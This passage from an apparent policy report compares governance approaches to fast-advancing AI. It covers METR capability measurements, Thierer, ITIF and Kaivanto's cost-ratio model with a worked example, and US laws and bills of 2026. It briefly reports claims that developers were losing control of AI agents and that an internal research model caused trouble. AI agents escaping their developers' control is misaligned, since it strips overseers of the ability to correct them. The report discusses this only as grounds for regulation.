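The most direct challenge to all this comes from Arizona State University's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025). In April 2025, Maynard had Deep Research, OpenAI's research tool, assess responsible innovation against *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems speed up their own development and may reach superintelligence by the end of the decade. The tool wrote the report, and Maynard reviewed and edited it, so the conclusions are not necessarily his.

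According to that report, responsible innovation depends on time to think, willingness to share information and collective deliberation, all of which are scarce in the scenario because capabilities jump every month and companies and governments guard their results. The report calls responsible innovation "insufficient alone" there, though not obsolete. Its options include international caps on computing power, licences for training runs above a certain size, inspectors modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and, among the "more radical ideas", emergency moratoria on some kinds of AI development. Requiring a licence before training begins is a red light in the earlier comparison, so several of these options are closer to precaution than to anything Maynard proposed in 2023.

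In his own writing from the same month, Maynard takes the speed seriously but doesn't propose such measures. Maynard (2025), in *The future of being human*, an essay on education, cites the prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that ten years will bring a century of progress in biology and medicine. Maynard still holds that people can steer innovation but cannot stop it, because the drive to innovate is "coded into our DNA". He calls for humility about our assumptions and a radical rethinking of how people learn. That may be good advice for schools, but it doesn't show how a regulator could keep up with a model that improves every few months.

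Measurements published in November 2026 show what keeping pace with AI would involve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original set of tasks. The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and it shows some capabilities still growing exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

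With a doubling every four months, the horizon grows by about 70% between one quarterly Planner review and the next, and eightfold in a year. If a rule took two years to draft and pass, the horizon of the models it governed would grow 64-fold in that time. A longer horizon does not necessarily mean greater danger, and an agent that books hotels may not change much. But the agent that the company tested in January could run on a much more capable model by December, and the January test would then be weak evidence of how it behaves.

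The same research found slower progress in some areas. Newsroom America reports that models did less well on tasks that need judgement. When METR had them design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. This doesn't help Maynard much, because it suggests that AI is speeding up the work that regulators must check more than it is speeding up the checking.

Secrecy is as much of a problem as speed. Earlier in November, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. He puts this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. In *Updates from METR report*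 (2026), Davidson also expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he considers a runaway acceleration after that "far from inevitable" because a shortage of computing power could still slow it down.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR at least saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it. Agile regulators, who are meant to learn from the technology as it develops, would need a legal right to the same access before they urgently needed the evidence.

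One way to make rules faster is to write the trigger in advance, so that stricter testing applies automatically once models pass a set time horizon. The measurements are good enough to consider this, but they are not precise. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, a trigger set in hours could take effect about five months too early or too late.

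## How does his position compare with others on governing AI?

Agile regulation doesn't settle what the default policy should be, and Adam Thierer sees this as the problem for any position between the two principles. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, he grants that many hybrid approaches exist, but says the crucial issue is whether the law's initial default for AI is closer to a red light or a green one. That default determines whether a company needs permission to release a new model.

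### Thierer and the first rule

Thierer thinks the default matters so much partly because rules rarely change. He cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. If AI rules follow the same pattern, they will often stay as first written. This is as much a reason to avoid a careless permissive default as a restrictive one, since a law that allows every model to be released could be just as hard to tighten. Given this record, Maynard's agile regulation would also be very unusual.

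Thierer and Maynard are closer on methods than their labels suggest. Thierer writes that responsible innovation practices can help shape the governance of AI, so long as regulators don't fall back on rigid precaution. He even thinks there may already be grounds to stop some police uses of algorithmic profiling. Maynard accepts that developers learn from failure. They differ over how much anyone can learn before release. Thierer argues that advance rules miss unforeseen harms, which emerge only in use, while Maynard wants developers and the public to foresee more of them.

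This doesn't tell a regulator what to do with an untested frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems) whose developer doesn't yet know everything it can do. Maynard's texts on AI don't settle the question. Some of his earlier work points to red, including his support for holding back clinical germline editing and the approval of European safety-data rules in his chapter with Hansen. His claim that society can steer AI but not stop it points to green, as does the Risk Innovation Planner, which leaves the release date to the company.

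A legislature can't avoid deciding whether companies may release AI systems, because a company may release whatever the law doesn't forbid. A government that adopted only what Maynard has spelled out for AI would therefore allow release by default, whatever he might prefer.

### What precaution costs

ITIF, the think tank that nominated Elon Musk for its Luddite Award, argues directly for giving AI a green light. In 2019 it published "Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence", by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin. In announcing the report, ITIF contrasted precaution with an "innovation principle", the idea that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks. Under this principle, governments should clear the way for new technology and build guardrails where necessary.

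According to ITIF, precaution makes AI slower and more expensive to develop, and leads to less innovation, poorer quality and slower adoption. ITIF also says consumers get fewer options, higher prices and a worse experience, while the economy grows less, society gains less, and the country becomes less competitive and less secure, particularly against China. ITIF counts some of these losses more than once, since a product that arrives late and costs more will also spread slowly and add less to growth. The point about quality is more interesting if Hoffman and Beato are right that AI improves through use.

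Castro says that "speculative concerns" should not hold back "concrete benefits", but the benefits of a new model are also speculative before its release. A company can only estimate how many people will save time with it, just as a critic can only estimate how many will lose money. ITIF's ten items also cover only the mistake of holding back something good.

Its recommendations are more moderate than its title. They include pilot programmes, help for workers who have to change jobs, rules suited to each sector, and the same standard of performance for AI as for humans. The last is a useful check on precaution. If human travel agents make a wrong payment in two of every thousand bookings and an AI agent does so in one, banning the AI means more wrong payments. The comparison is less reassuring when errors are linked, because one faulty model can repeat the same mistake for every customer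 at once, while human mistakes are scattered.

Maynard agrees with ITIF that innovation drives growth and that delay has drawbacks, and nothing in his work conflicts with pilot programmes or help for displaced workers. He gives much more weight than ITIF does to harms that nobody can yet measure and to the question of who loses when a technology succeeds, which was his point about the Luddites. ITIF might also consider his position precautionary, because it applies that label to policies that treat AI as too dangerous without strict regulatory intervention, and some of the regulation Maynard asks for could well be strict.

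### The case for approval or a halt

Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argues for acting before AI causes harm in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He wrote on 13 September that developers were losing control of AI agents and that the technology was advancing faster than even the AI laboratories had believed possible. He compared the situation with social media, where he thought Congress had failed by leaving private companies to regulate themselves. Targeted News Service carried his announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

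The comparison with social media supports some kind of regulation, but a law passed late might still repair much of the damage social media has done. The case for requiring approval before release also depends on some harms being impossible to correct afterward. A company can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and nothing can bring back people killed by a weapon that somebody used the model to build. Thierer himself lists irreversible harm as a ground for precaution, so he and the supporters of licensing disagree mainly about how many models carry such a risk and who has to prove it.

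*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states could in theory have a legal duty to regulate AI under the precautionary principle. The principle began in environmental protection, and international law has since extended it to public health and to potentially dangerous technologies. Under the principle, scientists' continuing disagreement about whether AI threatens humanity's survival does not justify delay, although opponents of regulation cite that disagreement as a reason to wait. The argument applies the Rio Declaration's reasoning to AI and, like the declaration, leaves open whether the duty calls for a licence, a halt or only an inspection.

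Approval before release also does nothing about dangers inside the company. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 followed trouble with a research model that had not reached the public. Anyone worried about such cases has a reason to want control over development itself. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement shows that many insiders take the danger seriously, but it doesn't commit anyone to use those tools, and a company gives up very little by signing until they exist.

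Maynard agrees with these advocates that harms may come too fast to repair and that companies should not decide AI's course among themselves. His claim that nobody can stop AI is an objection to halting development, but a much weaker one to slowing it down or to licensing it, which lets it continue under conditions. Both slowing and licensing could reasonably count as steering. He could support either without contradicting his earlier work, but he hasn't clearly done so.

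### Counting both kinds of error

Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir present permissionless innovation as the opposite of precaution in a white paper that the Emotional AI Lab describes in *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*. Kim Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that the two principles are opposites only in their strong forms.

Kaivanto, who works at Lancaster University, uses Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration as the model of weak precaution. The weak innovation principle comes from a European industry group, which has asked since 2013 that EU institutions fully assess how any new rule would affect innovation. A regulator can follow both principles. Weak precaution requires it to take seriously the risk of admitting a harmful technology, even without scientific certainty, and the weak innovation principle requires it to account fully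 for the risk of blocking a harmless one.

The strong forms of the precautionary principle and permissionless innovation conflict because their supporters refuse to trade one value against another. Someone who thinks no economic gain could justify the loss of a single species is in effect treating that loss as infinitely bad. Kaivanto places ITIF's 2019 report at the opposite extreme from the strictest precaution. That seems harsh, because ITIF allows for guardrails.

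Once both costs are finite, the decision depends on their ratio:

R = (chance the product is harmless × cost of blocking a harmless product) ÷ (chance the product is harmful × cost of admitting a harmful product)

Each cost is the extra loss compared with making the right decision. When R is very low, the regulator should show a red light at once, and when it is very high, a green one. In between, Kaivanto recommends an amber light, under which the regulator waits, monitors and bases the decision on the evidence. The width of the amber zone depends on how well the available tests distinguish harmful products from harmless ones.

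In a simplified example with invented numbers, a regulator must decide whether to allow 100 AI agents that book flights and pay bills. Ten have a serious flaw, but nobody knows which. Blocking a sound agent costs the public $10 million in lost benefits. A flawed agent costs its users $90 million in the month before its maker finds the flaw and withdraws the agent. A test flags eight of the ten flawed agents, but also 18 of the 90 sound ones.

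If the regulator releases all the agents, the ten flawed ones cost $900 million. If it blocks them all, the public loses $900 million in benefits from the 90 sound agents, so R is 1. If it follows the test, it wrongly blocks 18 sound agents and wrongly admits two flawed ones. Each type of error costs $180 million, for a total of $360 million, so the light should be amber.

Now suppose the makers publish their agents for anyone to download. A flawed agent still costs $90 million a month, but the losses continue for ten months because nobody can withdraw the copies. This irreversibility alone lowers R to 0.1. At the other extreme, banks might refund most of the stolen money and recover it from the thieves, which would cut the loss from a flawed agent to $9 million and raise R to 10.

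| Loss from one flawed agent | Release all | Follow the test | Block all | Best light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million (mostly recovered) | $90 million | $198 million | $900 million | Green |
| $90 million (withdrawn after a month) | $900 million | $360 million | $900 million | Amber |
| $900 million (nobody can withdraw it) | $9,000 million | $1,980 million | $900 million | Red |

In the irreversible case, the regulator should block even the agents that pass the test, because the two flawed agents the test misses do too much damage. If a better test caught 99% of flawed agents and wrongly flagged only 1% of sound ones, following it would cost about $99 million on average, and the light would return to amber. Companies that want a quick release therefore have good reason to pay for better tests.

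The case for waiting is stronger than the table shows. A regulator that blocks an agent today can admit it next year, when better tests exist, but one that has allowed the download can't undo it. Kaivanto counts the lost chance to decide later among the losses from admitting a harmful product, an idea that goes back to Arrow and Fisher's 1974 work on whether to develop wilderness land. Precaution can also create hidden hazards. When governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals and added to global warming. In Kaivanto's scheme, hazards like these add to the losses from blocking.

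For Maynard, the scheme supplies a rule for weighing lost benefits against injuries, which risk innovation lacks. But it works only if people will put a finite price on everything at stake, and Maynard's list of values includes deeply held beliefs and a sense of identity. Kaivanto also concedes that opposing groups will dispute the numbers. If people stop trusting the tests altogether, the amber zone disappears, because those who think R is below 1 will demand a ban and those who think it is above 1 will demand no restrictions.

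Kaivanto sees regulatory sandboxes as the practical form of amber. A sandbox is a supervised trial, usually of about six months, in which a company tries a product on a limited scale while the regulator learns how large a loss each of the two mistakes would cause. This suits the booking agent well. Kaivanto argues that it doesn't suit a frontier model, because its uses are too many and too open-ended for anyone to list, let alone assign losses to. Without estimates of those losses, R can't be calculated. The reconciliation is convincing for particular products, but like Maynard's texts, it leaves the case of frontier models open.

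### Where current rules fall

The laws and bills of late 2026 range from green to red, based on what a developer must do before releasing a model. This placement is this report's interpretation. The sponsors don't use these colours, and neither Thierer nor Kaivanto has classified the laws or bills.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Before release | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed in September, voluntary | No legal duty | Green |
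| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework | Green, with monitoring |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework | Green, with monitoring |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Evaluation, with a government power to block | Amber |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government tests and safety standards | Close to red |
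| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Approval | Red |

President Trump and six AI companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has had some effect. The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An outside auditor could find faults that a company would miss or prefer to ignore, but the company can still release the model because the accord is voluntary.

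California's SB 53 is binding. According to Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025), it requires large AI companies to report their safety standards and catastrophic risks. It is milder than SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, although he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

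New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but requires faster reporting. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The difference matters for harms that spread. If a harm starts with one victim, the number of victims doubles every day, and the company notices immediately, the harm will have reached eight people by New York's deadline and nearly 33,000 by California's. Both laws give officials the kind of evidence that agile regulation depends on, but neither requires developers to wait for that evidence before a release.

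The three bills in Congress would all set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, though the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, so policy on the most advanced models may already be more precautionary in practice than the written law suggests.

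They nevertheless consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before staff use them and before the public does, whereas the MONITOR Act relies on independent organisations for its checks. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which comes closest to what the signatories of Pacing the Frontier asked for. The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.
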